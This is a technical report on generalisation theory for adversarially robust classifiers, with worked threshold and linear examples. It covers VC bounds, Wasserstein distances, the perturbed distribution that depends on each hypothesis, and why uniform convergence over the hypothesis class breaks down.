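# Generalisation theory for adversarially robust learning when the perturbed distribution depends on the hypothesis

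## Risk, generalisation and worst-case input perturbations

Adversarially robust learning studies classifiers whose inputs somebody may tamper with. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and small stickers on a traffic sign can fool a self-driving car, as Montasser (2023) describes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*. Engineers can train a classifier to withstand such changes on the images in its training set. Whether it also withstands them on other images is a separate question for generalisation theory, which relates performance on a sample to performance on new data.

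Generalisation theory normally assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution. An adversary complicates this because the most damaging change to an input depends on the classifier. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs therefore face different perturbed photographs. The ordinary theory comes first because everything later either uses it or works around it.

### Learning from a sample

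An example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its correct label. Examples are drawn independently from a distribution P that the learner doesn't know. A hypothesis h is a function that predicts a label from an input, and the learner chooses one from a class H, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. A loss ℓ scores each prediction. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

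The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from P. With the zero-one loss, it is the probability of a mistake. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h over the n training examples, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. R(h) cannot be computed because P is unknown, so R̂(h) serves as an estimate, and generalisation theory is about when that estimate is close to R(h).

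It is a very good one for a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive. The losses of h on the n examples are then independent random numbers with mean R(h), and their average settles down quickly. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact for losses between 0 and 1. For any tolerance α,

Pr( |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ α ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁵, or about 0.013. The error rate measured on 1,000 test examples will therefore differ from a given classifier's true error rate by five percentage points or more at most about 1.3% of the time. The bound does not depend on the complexity of h or the dimension of the inputs.

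Learning breaks the condition because the learner picks h after seeing the sample, and picks it for doing well on that sample. Suppose H holds a thousand hypotheses that are no better than coin flips and make their mistakes independently, and the sample has ten examples. Each hypothesis has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. A learner that then selects such a hypothesis has chosen one with an empirical risk of zero but a risk of one half.

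More data would fix that case, but not every case. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw inputs uniformly between 0 and 1 and label them −1 below one half and +1 above it. Their hypothesis stores the training labels and predicts +1 everywhere else. It makes no mistakes on the sample, however large n is, but it is wrong on half of all new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any memorising rule fixed in advance, but it does not apply to this one because the learner built it from the sample.

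### Uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is a stronger condition that solves this problem. It holds when, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is at most α for every hypothesis in H simultaneously. The bound therefore applies to whichever hypothesis in H the learner picks, even if the choice depends on the data.

The main beneficiary is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the rule that outputs a hypothesis ĥ in H with the smallest empirical risk. If h* is the best hypothesis in H, then

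R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + α ≤ R̂(h*) + α ≤ R(h*) + 2α.

The outer two steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one is the definition of ERM.

For a finite class, the proof adds up the probabilities that the sample is misleading for each hypothesis. The probability that it is misleading for at least one is therefore at most 2|H| exp(−2nα²). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives from this that n ≥ (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2α² examples are enough. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,060 examples for one hypothesis, 2,440 for a thousand and 3,820 for a million, so a class a million times larger requires less than four times as much data.

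Counting hypotheses gives no useful bound when H is infinite, as it is for any network with real-valued weights. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by imagining a second independent sample, also of size n. If the error rates on the two samples are close for every h, both are close to the risk. Hypotheses that assign the same labels to all 2n points have the same error rates on both samples, so we only need to count distinct labelings.

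The VC dimension d controls that number. It is the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way. Take thresholds on a line, which answer + at or above some cut-off and − below it. They can give a single point either label, but they can never give + to the left point of a pair and − to the right one, so d = 1. Halfspaces in D dimensions have VC dimension D + 1. Straight lines in the plane can therefore label some set of three points in all eight ways, and no set of four in all sixteen. Beyond d points the count of labelings grows only polynomially, a fact known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma. On 100 points in the plane, lines achieve at most 166,751 labelings out of roughly 10³⁰. The resulting bound, in the form Zhao gives, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every h in H, with C a universal constant:

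R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( C (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The VC dimension d is not a count of parameters, since the rules that output the sign of sin(ax) have one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, in ordinary classification ERM approaches the best risk in H on every distribution if and only if d is finite.

The sample complexity of ordinary learning is the baseline for robust learning. Up to constants, the best ordinary learners need (d + ln(1/δ))/α² examples to come within α of the best risk in H, but only (d + ln(1/δ))/α in the realisable case, where some hypothesis in H has zero risk. The realisable case needs fewer because a hypothesis with risk above α makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, and ruling this out is easier than estimating an error rate. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with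 Optimal VC Rates*, point out that matching lower bounds exist for both cases, so no ordinary learner can improve on these rates across all distributions.

Rademacher complexity measures a class on the actual distribution instead of the worst one. Attach to each sample point zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function in a class F correlates with these meaningless signs:

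Rad(F) = E sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ).

A class that can fit pure noise scores high. If F is the set of loss functions of the hypotheses in H, with values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For binary functions, the complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n) (*Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, 2021). It can be far smaller on a benign distribution.

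Covering numbers suit losses that vary continuously. The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in F lies within distance r of one of them. If distance is the largest difference at any point, the finite-class argument applies to the N(r) representatives, and the average of any other function in F is within r of its representative's, both on the sample and under the distribution. The gap is then at most 2r + √( (ln 2N(r) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). Dudley's entropy integral refines this by combining covers at all scales r, with distance measured on the sample. *A Statistical Learning Theory Framework for Supervised Pattern Discovery* (2013) bounds the gap in this way by the expected value of 24 ∫ √( ln N(r) / n ) dr, plus √( 8 ln(2/δ) / n ).

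These bounds describe how the amount of data needed grows and which quantities it depends on, but none of them certifies the performance of a particular large network. Zhao shows that networks with p parameters and on-off activations have VC dimension of order at most p log p, so the VC bound becomes informative only once n is at least about as large as p. Many networks in practice have far more parameters than training examples.

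### Adding an adversary

In adversarially robust learning, an adversary can change each input x before the classifier receives it. The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that can replace x. For images, U(x) is usually the set of images whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x. A common setting is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

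The worst-case loss of h on (x, y) is the largest loss h suffers at any point of U(x), with the label y unchanged. Its expectation is the adversarial risk,

R_adv(h) = E sup over z in U(x) of ℓ(h(z), y),

where the expectation is over (x, y) drawn from P. The literature also uses the names robust risk and robust error. The adversary acts only at test time here. The training examples are clean draws from P, and if U(x) contains nothing but x itself, adversarial risk is ordinary risk again.

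A threshold classifier shows how ordinary and adversarial risk can differ. Let inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with true label + from 0.5 upwards, and let h have its cut-off at exactly 0.5. Its ordinary risk is zero. If the adversary may move an input by up to ε = 0.05, it can push every input within 0.05 of the cut-off across it, so the adversarial risk is 0.1.

The empirical adversarial risk, R̂_adv(h), is the average worst-case loss of h over the training sample. Robust ERM chooses a hypothesis in H that minimises this risk, so it is a proper learner, meaning that it always outputs a member of H. For a neural network, it is hard both to find the worst point of U(x) for each example and to find the weights that minimise the resulting average loss. Adversarial training is the practical approximation, and *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026)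 treats it as a heuristic for robust ERM.

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back into U(x) if it has left. The weights are then updated to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the training procedure that Lee and Chung (2026) analyse in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* generates new ones against the current model at each iteration. The number of attack steps depends on the available compute. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, used ten steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and two steps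 on the much larger ImageNet.

Measurements by Luo and colleagues also show that adversarial performance can generalise badly. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255 and a ten-step attack, a network trained by an existing method called SGLR had an adversarial error of about 36% on the training images and 55% on the test images. This gap of almost 20 percentage points was the largest among the eight methods compared, and the smallest was 8.7 points, for their own method. On CIFAR-10, the gap ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points. The gap also tends to widen late in training, a pattern called robust overfitting.

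An unlucky draw of test images cannot explain the 20-point gap. If the 50,000 test images played no part in choosing the network, it can be treated as a fixed hypothesis, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of misjudging its error under a fixed attack by one point or more is below one in ten thousand. The attack is a less reliable part of the measurement. Ten gradient steps need not find the worst point of U(x), so both error figures are lower bounds on the true adversarial error. AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks, raised the test error of the same network to about 61%. The gap in true adversarial risk could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

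A network can do well against the adversary on its training images and much worse on other images from the same source. When does low adversarial risk on a sample imply low adversarial risk on new data? As Montasser notes, the usual defence of robust ERM has been to apply uniform convergence to the adversarial risk and argue that enough data must close the gap between the two. That argument requires the gap to be small for every hypothesis in H at once, with each hypothesis evaluated on its own worst-case inputs.

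## Writing worst-case loss as ordinary loss on a perturbed distribution

For each example, adversarial risk uses the largest loss over a set of points, while ordinary risk uses the loss at a single point. If we first move every example to the point where the hypothesis does worst, the ordinary loss there equals the adversarial loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) uses this observation to rewrite the adversarial risk of a hypothesis as its ordinary risk on another distribution.

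### The transport map and the perturbed distribution

Fix a hypothesis h. For each example (x, y), let x* be a point of U(x) at which the loss ℓ(h(z), y) is largest. The transport map of h is

T_h(x, y) = (x*, y).

The map T_h changes the input and keeps the label. When (x, y) is drawn from P, the distribution of the moved example T_h(x, y) is the perturbed distribution P_h. It is also called the pushforward of P by T_h, meaning that the probability of a set A under P_h is the probability under P of the examples that T_h sends into A.

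The threshold classifier from the previous section, with uniform inputs, a cut-off at 0.5 and ε = 0.05, gives an example of P_h. Let T_h move positives between 0.5 and 0.55 down by 0.05, and negatives between 0.45 and 0.5 up by 0.05, so that they cross the cut-off. All other examples stay put, because no permitted move makes h wrong on them. Under P_h the inputs are still uniform, but the two bands next to the cut-off have swapped labels. These bands hold a tenth of the data and h is wrong on all of it, so the ordinary risk of h under P_h is 0.1, which equals its adversarial risk under P.

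The equality holds in general. Write R_Q(h) for the ordinary risk of h under a distribution Q. Then

R_adv(h) = E_P [ sup over z in U(x) of ℓ(h(z), y) ]

= E_P [ ℓ(h(x*), y) ]

= E_{P_h} [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]

= R_{P_h}(h).

The first line is the definition of adversarial risk. The second holds because the loss reaches its maximum at x*. The third is a change of variables, which holds because drawing an example from P and then moving it gives the same average as drawing an already moved example from P_h. The last line is the definition of ordinary risk. The argument does not depend on the form of the classifier, the number of labels or the shape of U(x).

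The same rewriting works for the training sample. If T_h moves the n training examples, the average loss of h on the moved examples is the empirical adversarial risk of h. Adversarial training approximates this moved sample each time it attacks the current network.

T_h keeps the label y even if the true label at x* is different. This is a convention, and Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, contrasts it with a risk that compares the prediction at the moved input with the true label there. That risk is zero in the threshold example because h agrees with the true labels everywhere. Keeping the old label makes more sense when the perturbation is too faint to change what an image shows, which is usually the case.

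### How far the perturbed distribution is from P

The perturbed distribution cannot be very different from P, since no input has moved far. Wasserstein distances make this precise. A coupling of P and Q is a way of pairing their examples, or formally a joint distribution of pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z follows P and Z′ follows Q. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest average distance over all couplings, with the average taken after raising distances to the power p:

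W_p(P, Q) = inf over couplings of ( E d(Z, Z′)^p )^(1/p).

The distance between two examples is the distance between their inputs, plus an extra amount if their labels differ. W∞ uses the largest distance in the pairing rather than an average, ignoring pairs of total probability zero.

Let U(x) contain only points within ε of x. Tu and colleagues prove that W_p(P, P_h) ≤ ε for every p ≥ 1 by pairing each example with its own image under T_h. This is a valid coupling, and the labels agree in every pair. Therefore

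W_p(P, P_h)^p ≤ E d((x, y), T_h(x, y))^p = E d(x, x*)^p ≤ ε^p.

The first inequality holds because W_p is an infimum over all couplings and this is one of them. The last holds because x* is in U(x), so no pair in this coupling is more than ε apart. It follows that W∞(P, P_h) ≤ ε as well, which is the strongest of these bounds because W_p never exceeds W∞.

In the threshold example, T_h moves a tenth of the data by 0.05, so W1(P, P_h) is 0.005, while W∞(P, P_h) is 0.05.

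The bound does not depend on h. Each hypothesis in H may have its own perturbed distribution, but all these distributions lie in the same ball around P.

### Linear classifiers

We can write T_h in one line for a linear classifier, though nobody can write it down for a typical neural network. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let h predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the inputs weighted by w. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right. The common losses for linear classifiers never rise as the margin grows, so the worst point for h is the one with the smallest margin.

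Suppose the adversary adds a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. The new margin is

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩.

Only the second term depends on δ. To see how negative it can become, define the dual norm of w as the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all vectors u of norm at most 1:

‖w‖* = max over ‖u‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨w, u⟩.

Let v be a vector that attains this maximum. The adversary's best perturbation is δ = −yεv, which lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖*. No permitted δ can do better, because −yδ/ε is itself a vector of norm at most 1. The transport map is therefore

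T_h(x, y) = (x − yεv, y).

Take w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1), y = +1 and ε = 1. The original margin is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the adversary does best to subtract v = (0.6, 0.8), which is w scaled to length 1. The input moves to (1.4, 0.2) and the margin falls to 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. If ε limits the change in each coordinate separately, as with the max-norm used for images, the adversary can lower both coordinates by 1. The input then moves to (1, 0) and the margin falls to 3. If ε limits the sum of the absolute changes, the adversary does best to change only the coordinate with the largest weight.

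| Limit on the perturbation | v | New input | Dual norm of w | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) | 5 (Euclidean length) | 5 |
| Largest coordinate | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 7 (sum of absolute weights) | 3 |
| Sum of absolute changes | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 (largest absolute weight) | 6 |

The choice of norm matters much more in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If w weights them equally and has Euclidean length 1, a Euclidean perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by ε, but a max-norm perturbation of size ε can lower it by ε√3072, or about 55ε. In the generalisation theory of linear predictors, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) splits the worst-case Rademacher complexity into the ordinary term and one that grows with ε and depends on the dual norm.

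T_h shifts every positive example by the same vector, −εv, and every negative example by +εv. Each class therefore keeps its shape in P_h but moves towards the other class's side of the boundary.

A network's worst points have no such formula, so attacks such as PGD search for them. An attack that always stays inside U(x) still defines a map, and the examples it produces follow a distribution within ε of P. The ordinary risk of h on that distribution is at most R_adv(h), with equality only if the attack finds a worst point for almost every example. Measured adversarial error is therefore an ordinary error rate on some distribution within ε of P, which may not be P_h.

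### When a worst point exists

The definition of T_h assumes that some point of U(x) attains the largest loss. Tu and colleagues write x* as a maximiser without saying when one exists. For the zero-one loss, one exists whenever U(x) is not empty, because the loss takes only two values and so must attain its supremum.

Losses with a continuous range need further conditions. In D-dimensional space, it is enough for U(x) to be closed and bounded and for the loss to be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that its value at a point is at least as high as any limit of its values nearby. Every continuous loss qualifies, including the cross-entropy loss of a network with continuous activations. The risk bound that Tu and colleagues prove assumes upper semicontinuity, so the omission does not affect it as long as the perturbations are bounded.

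It fails, for example, when U(x) is the interval from −1 to 1 and the loss at z is equal to z for 0 ≤ z < 1 and zero everywhere else, including at z = 1. The supremum of the loss is 1. No point attains it, but the adversary can choose points with loss arbitrarily close to 1.

This suggests the repair. For a bounded loss and any η > 0, choose a point of U(x) whose loss is within η of the supremum, and let P_{h,η} be the resulting distribution. If the choice is measurable, then

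R_adv(h) − η ≤ R_{P_{h,η}}(h) ≤ R_adv(h).

All these distributions lie in the same Wasserstein ball, and η can be as small as we like. A bound that holds for every distribution in the ball therefore still holds for the adversarial risk.

Ties are more common than missing maximisers. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the linear example above has zero loss throughout U(x) under any of the three limits, so every point is a worst point. The equality R_adv(h) = R_{P_h}(h) holds however ties are broken, but P_h depends on how they are broken, so it is well defined only once we fix a rule for ties. In the threshold example, T_h could move each reachable positive to the middle of the stretch it can reach on the wrong side, instead of as far as possible. The moved positives would then lie between 0.475 and 0.5 instead of between 0.45 and 0.5. The risk of h is 0.1 in both cases, but a different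 classifier with its cut-off at 0.475 gets half of the moved positives wrong under the original rule and none under the new one.

One way to remove ties is to penalise the adversary for distance. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study an adversary who may move an input anywhere but incurs a penalty of λ times the squared distance. The worst point then maximises f(z) − λ‖z − x‖², where f is the loss. They show that a measurable choice of worst points exists, and that the moved examples follow a worst-case distribution for the penalised problem. If the gradient of f is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L times the distance moved, then any λ above L/2 makes the maximiser unique. This condition is hard to use for a neural network. L is hard to compute, known upper bounds on related constants are enormous, and a λ large enough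 to guarantee uniqueness keeps the moved inputs so close to the originals that the adversary has little effect. With a more realistic λ, the penalised loss again has several local maxima.

Their analysis also shows how an attack can be suboptimal when transport is penalised. Gradient ascent treats each input separately, and in one of their examples it sends two inputs to each other's natural destination. Swapping the destinations would produce the same perturbed distribution at a lower transport cost. In the standard problem with a hard limit ε, distance within U(x) isn't penalised, so this inefficiency doesn't affect the adversary's objective.

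### When the map and the worst-case loss are measurable

The adversarial risk is an expectation, so it exists only if the worst-case loss is measurable as a function of (x, y), and P_h exists only if the map T_h is measurable. Neither condition follows from the measurability of h, because the worst-case loss is a supremum over uncountably many points.

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, construct a classifier that shows the problem. Borel sets, the usual measurable sets, are those that can be built from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. Some Borel subsets of a square have a projection onto one side that is not Borel. Pydi and Jog take such a subset and bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε. A point on the cylinder's axis is within ε of the bent set only if the set contains a point in the same cross-section, so the axis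 points from which an adversary can reach the set form a copy of that projection. A classifier that predicts + on the bent set and − elsewhere is measurable, but the set of inputs that the adversary can turn into + is not Borel.

The problem is mostly technical. Sets like this shadow become measurable once we complete the distribution by also assigning probability zero to every subset of a set of probability zero. Pydi and Jog prove that, after completion, the adversarial risk is well defined for every Borel measurable loss when U(x) is a closed ball. They also construct a measurable map that attains the worst case for the zero-one loss, and such a map also exists for upper semicontinuous losses in D-dimensional space. In both cases, T_h and P_h therefore exist. If the data have a density, it doesn't matter whether the adversary may move an input by exactly ε or only by less, because the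 inputs for which this changes the outcome have total probability zero.

The learning theory later in this report allows perturbation sets that are not balls. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) is never empty. In a footnote, they assume that every hypothesis and its worst-case loss are measurable, and that H satisfies some mild conditions. The conditions on H are needed for uniform convergence, which concerns the largest generalisation gap over all of H. This gap is a supremum over a possibly uncountable class, and the probability that it exceeds a given value is defined only if it is measurable.

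Hanneke and Shaeiri do not need the conditions on H. Their learner averages the predictions of many hypotheses into a score. They assume that the chosen hypotheses are measurable and that the largest and smallest scores over U(x) depend measurably on the sample and the input. They point out that these assumptions do not follow from a finite VC dimension, so some condition of this kind has to be assumed separately. Their proof takes a supremum over H at one step, but only after fixing finitely many points. H can label those points in only finitely many ways, so the supremum is a maximum over a finite list. They also allow U(x) to be empty, in which case the loss is zero.

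Neither paper assumes a measurable T_h. Both work with the worst-case loss directly and never need to select worst points measurably across all inputs. Defining P_h does require this. The requirement causes no difficulty for continuous networks and closed balls, but for arbitrary U(x), the perturbed distribution requires slightly stronger assumptions than the adversarial risk.

### Moving points and choosing distributions

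The W∞ ball of radius ε contains P_h and many other distributions. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that h has no higher risk on any of them than on P_h. An adversary who picks any distribution in the ball therefore inflicts the same risk on h as one who moves individual points by at most ε, so replacing P_h by the worst distribution in the ball does not overstate the adversarial risk.

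For each label y, the adversary that perturbs the distribution may only replace the conditional distribution of inputs given y with one within W∞ distance ε, and it must leave the label proportions unchanged. Otherwise it could relabel examples, which the adversary that perturbs individual inputs cannot do.

The bound from earlier in this section gives one direction, since moving points by at most ε produces a distribution in the ball. For the other direction, we need to show that any distribution Q in the ball can be produced by moving points of P by at most ε. W∞ is an infimum over couplings, so a distance of at most ε only guarantees, for each positive integer k, a coupling of P and Q in which no pair is more than ε + 1/k apart. Pydi and Jog show that no probability mass escapes to infinity along this sequence of couplings. Some subsequence therefore converges to a coupling of P and Q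 in which no pair is more than ε apart. For each input x with label y, this limiting coupling gives a probability distribution over destinations within ε of x, and an adversary who moves points according to these distributions turns P into Q.

The instructions may involve chance. If all the positives sit at a single point, a map like T_h has to send them all to the same destination, while Q might spread them over a whole interval. Random moves therefore reach more distributions than maps do. They don't inflict more risk, because the average loss over several destinations in U(x) is never above the largest loss in U(x). When T_h exists and is measurable, the whole argument fits in one line:

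R_adv(h) = R_{P_h}(h) ≤ sup over Q in the W∞ ball of R_Q(h) ≤ R_adv(h).

The first and last terms are equal, so all the terms between them are equal too. P_h is therefore a worst distribution for h in the W∞ ball, and writing the worst-case loss as ordinary loss on P_h is exact. The later paper by Pydi and Jog shows that the supremum over the ball equals the adversarial risk even for measurable losses that have no worst point.

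A W1 ball of the same radius gives a looser bound because it limits only the average distance that points move. In the threshold example with radius 0.05, the ball contains distributions on which h is wrong almost 45% of the time, while the adversarial risk is 10%.

The W∞ ball here is centred on the true distribution P, which the learner doesn't know. A ball around the training sample can't replace it in general. Pydi cites a result by Bertsimas and colleagues that if the data have unbounded support, no W∞ ball around the sample contains P, whatever its radius. This is because a finite sample leaves some possible inputs arbitrarily far from every training point.

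The equality also holds for only one hypothesis at a time, because P_h is a worst distribution for h, and another classifier may have its highest loss on a quite different distribution in the same ball.

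## Why the perturbed distribution changes with the hypothesis

The worst perturbation of an input generally depends on the hypothesis. In some hypothesis classes, though, each input has a perturbation that is worst for every hypothesis, so robust learning is ordinary learning on the perturbed data.

### A class with a single perturbed distribution

Take all thresholds that answer + at or above a cut-off c and − below it, and let the adversary move an input by up to ε. A positive example is hardest at x − ε, because if any permitted point falls below the cut-off, that one does. For the same reason a negative example is hardest at x + ε. Neither statement mentions c, so with labels written as +1 and −1 the map

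T(x, y) = (x − yε, y)

is a transport map for every threshold in the class.

The previous section broke ties by moving only the examples that could cross the cut-off, which gives each threshold its own perturbed distribution. Moving every example the full distance produces the same worst-case losses, but with a single perturbed distribution P′ for every threshold in the class.

If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the true label is + from 0.5 upwards, and ε = 0.05, then under P′ the positives lie between 0.45 and 0.95 and the negatives between 0.05 and 0.55. A threshold classifier with cut-off 0.3 misclassifies the moved negatives between 0.3 and 0.55, so its adversarial risk is 0.25. Every cut-off from 0.45 to 0.55 has an adversarial risk of 0.1, and all other cut-offs have a higher risk.

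A learner can therefore shift each training example by ε against its label and run ordinary ERM. The shifted examples are independent draws from P′, and the class has VC dimension 1, so the usual bounds apply.

The trick also works in higher dimensions if the adversary has a max-norm limit and no classifier in the class ever switches from + to − when a coordinate increases. The worst move is then to lower every coordinate by ε for positive examples and raise every coordinate by ε for negative ones. Linear classifiers with non-negative weights have this property. If the weights can have either sign, the worst move depends on which of the 2^D possible sign patterns they have.

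### Two classifiers with different worst points

Let x = (0.5, 0.5) have label +1, and let the absolute changes to its coordinates sum to at most ε = 1. The classifier h₁ predicts the sign of the first coordinate and h₂ the sign of the second, with zero counting as positive. Moving x to (−0.5, 0.5) makes h₁ wrong but leaves h₂ right, and moving it to (0.5, −0.5) does the reverse.

No tie-breaking rule can remove the dependence here, because a point that fools both classifiers must have two negative coordinates, and reaching one takes a total change of more than ε = 1. If ε limited the Euclidean length instead, the adversary could fool both classifiers by moving to (−0.1, −0.1), about 0.85 away, and they would share a worst point for the zero-one loss. Their worst points for the logistic loss would still differ, because that loss falls strictly as the margin grows and so has a single worst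 point for each classifier.

Under the earlier limit on absolute changes, if P puts all its probability on this one example, both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 1. If the adversary must instead commit to a distribution before learning which classifier it will face, the two risks add up to at most 1, because no permitted point fools both. The highest risk it can then guarantee is one half, which is half of what it can cause when it knows the classifier. It achieves this by sending half of the probability to each classifier's worst point.

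### Testing on data perturbed against another classifier

For any two hypotheses h and g,

R_{P_g}(h) ≤ R_{P_h}(h) = R_adv(h).

The inequality holds because T_g moves x to a point of U(x), where the loss of h is at most its largest loss over U(x), and averaging over P preserves this bound. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to successive versions of a network during adversarial training, where g is an earlier or later version of h.

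Apart from sampling error, a classifier's error rate on a fixed perturbed test set therefore cannot exceed its adversarial risk, but it can be lower. If a laboratory attacks one network and tests others on the perturbed images, a high error rate indicates high adversarial risk for any network tested. A low error rate may only mean that the network has different weak points from the one attacked. In the example above, h₁ has zero risk on the data perturbed against h₂ but an adversarial risk of 1, which is the largest possible gap.

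Random perturbations have the same defect. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) proves this for weighted majority votes. Drawing several perturbations per example, and counting an error if any of them succeeds, can only bring the measured risk closer to the adversarial risk.

They also bound the shortfall. For the zero-one loss and data perturbed against g, their bound becomes

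R_adv(h) − R_{P_g}(h) ≤ TV(P_h, P_g),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds because "h is wrong" is one such event. It is often too loose to help. If P is concentrated on one image and the two attacks end at points a hair apart, the total variation distance is 1, even if h is wrong at both points and the true shortfall is zero.

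### Where the ordinary argument stops working

Tu and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical learning "cannot be directly applied" because P_h depends on h. They are right, but much of the ordinary argument still holds even though one step fails.

If we choose the hypothesis h before drawing the data, T_h is a fixed map and the perturbed examples are independent draws from P_h. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the gap between R̂_adv(h) and R_adv(h) exactly as it does for ordinary risk.

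The generalisation bound for a finite class also holds when the perturbed distribution depends on the hypothesis. Its proof adds up the probabilities that the sample is misleading for each hypothesis, and these events need not concern the same distribution. The earlier figure of about 2,440 examples for a thousand hypotheses therefore also applies to adversarial risk, for any perturbation set.

The argument fails for infinite classes. The VC bound can count labelings instead of hypotheses because hypotheses that label the sample points identically have the same error rate on them, but their adversarial error rates may differ. For example, thresholds at 0.30 and 0.34 both label the input 0.36 as +, but an adversary with ε = 0.05 can move it to 0.31, where they disagree.

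For thresholds that all point the same way, we can count labelings of the shifted points, because the whole class shares these points. In general, each hypothesis has its own shifted points and its own P_h, so the hypotheses share neither a sample on which to count labelings nor a distribution to which the averages could converge. Counting labelings of every point in every U(x) would cover all cases, but the VC dimension of H does not bound this count when U(x) is a ball, because a ball contains infinitely many points and the VC dimension limits the number of labelings only on finite sets.

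When the learner chooses a hypothesis ĥ from the sample, the map T_ĥ depends on the whole sample, so where it moves one training example can depend on all the others. The moved examples are therefore no longer independent draws from P_ĥ.

A small example shows how badly this can mislead. Let every label be +, let inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let ε = 0.01. Given ten examples, the learner outputs the ĥ that predicts + within 0.01 of a training input and − elsewhere. No permitted move of a training input changes ĥ's prediction, so its empirical adversarial risk is zero. A new input withstands every permitted move only if ĥ predicts + everywhere within 0.01 of it. Apart from the training inputs, this happens only between neighbouring training inputs that are at most 0.02 apart. Ten inputs leave at most nine such gaps, with a total length of at most 0.18, so the adversarial risk of ĥ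 is at least 82%. If the moved training examples were ten independent draws from P_ĥ, ĥ would classify them all correctly with probability below one in twenty million.

Ordinary learning also has a selection problem, as the memorising rule in the first section showed, but there the examples remain independent draws from P. Losing that independence can do serious harm even when every label is correct. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) studies correctly labelled training sets that mix representative and unrepresentative examples. The resulting dependence between examples provably makes several approaches to generalisation fail, including leave-one-out arguments and ensemble methods.

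Fresh data restore independence, because examples that were not used to choose ĥ become independent draws from P_ĥ when perturbed against it. But a test set gives no guarantee about the hypothesis before training produces it.

Another way to avoid the dependence is to perturb the data against a different classifier. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) does this because adversarial training is hard to analyse directly. It trains a first classifier on clean data, uses that classifier to determine the perturbations, and trains a second classifier on the perturbed data. The second classifier's training distribution therefore stays fixed while it learns. The paper uses this set-up to study performance under shifted test data. By the inequality above, the set-up would give only a lower bound on adversarial risk.

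### Moving the map into the loss

All these difficulties come from keeping the loss fixed and letting the distribution vary with the hypothesis. We can instead keep the distribution fixed and let the loss vary. If L_h(x, y) is the worst-case loss of h on (x, y), then R_adv(h) = E_P L_h(x, y), and the distribution is P for every hypothesis. The training examples are independent draws from P, however the learner uses them, and R̂_adv(h) is the ordinary sample average of L_h.

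Uniform convergence now has its usual meaning, with the worst-case loss class { L_h : h in H } in place of H. For the zero-one loss, Montasser gives the number of examples that guarantees a gap of at most α for all hypotheses at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is of order

( d_L + ln(1/δ) ) / α²,

where d_L is the VC dimension of the worst-case loss class.

Classical theory still applies, but to the class of robust losses rather than to H itself. Without an adversary, the zero-one losses have the same VC dimension d as H, but the VC dimension d_L of the robust losses can be arbitrarily larger than d, even when d = 1, as a later section shows by construction.

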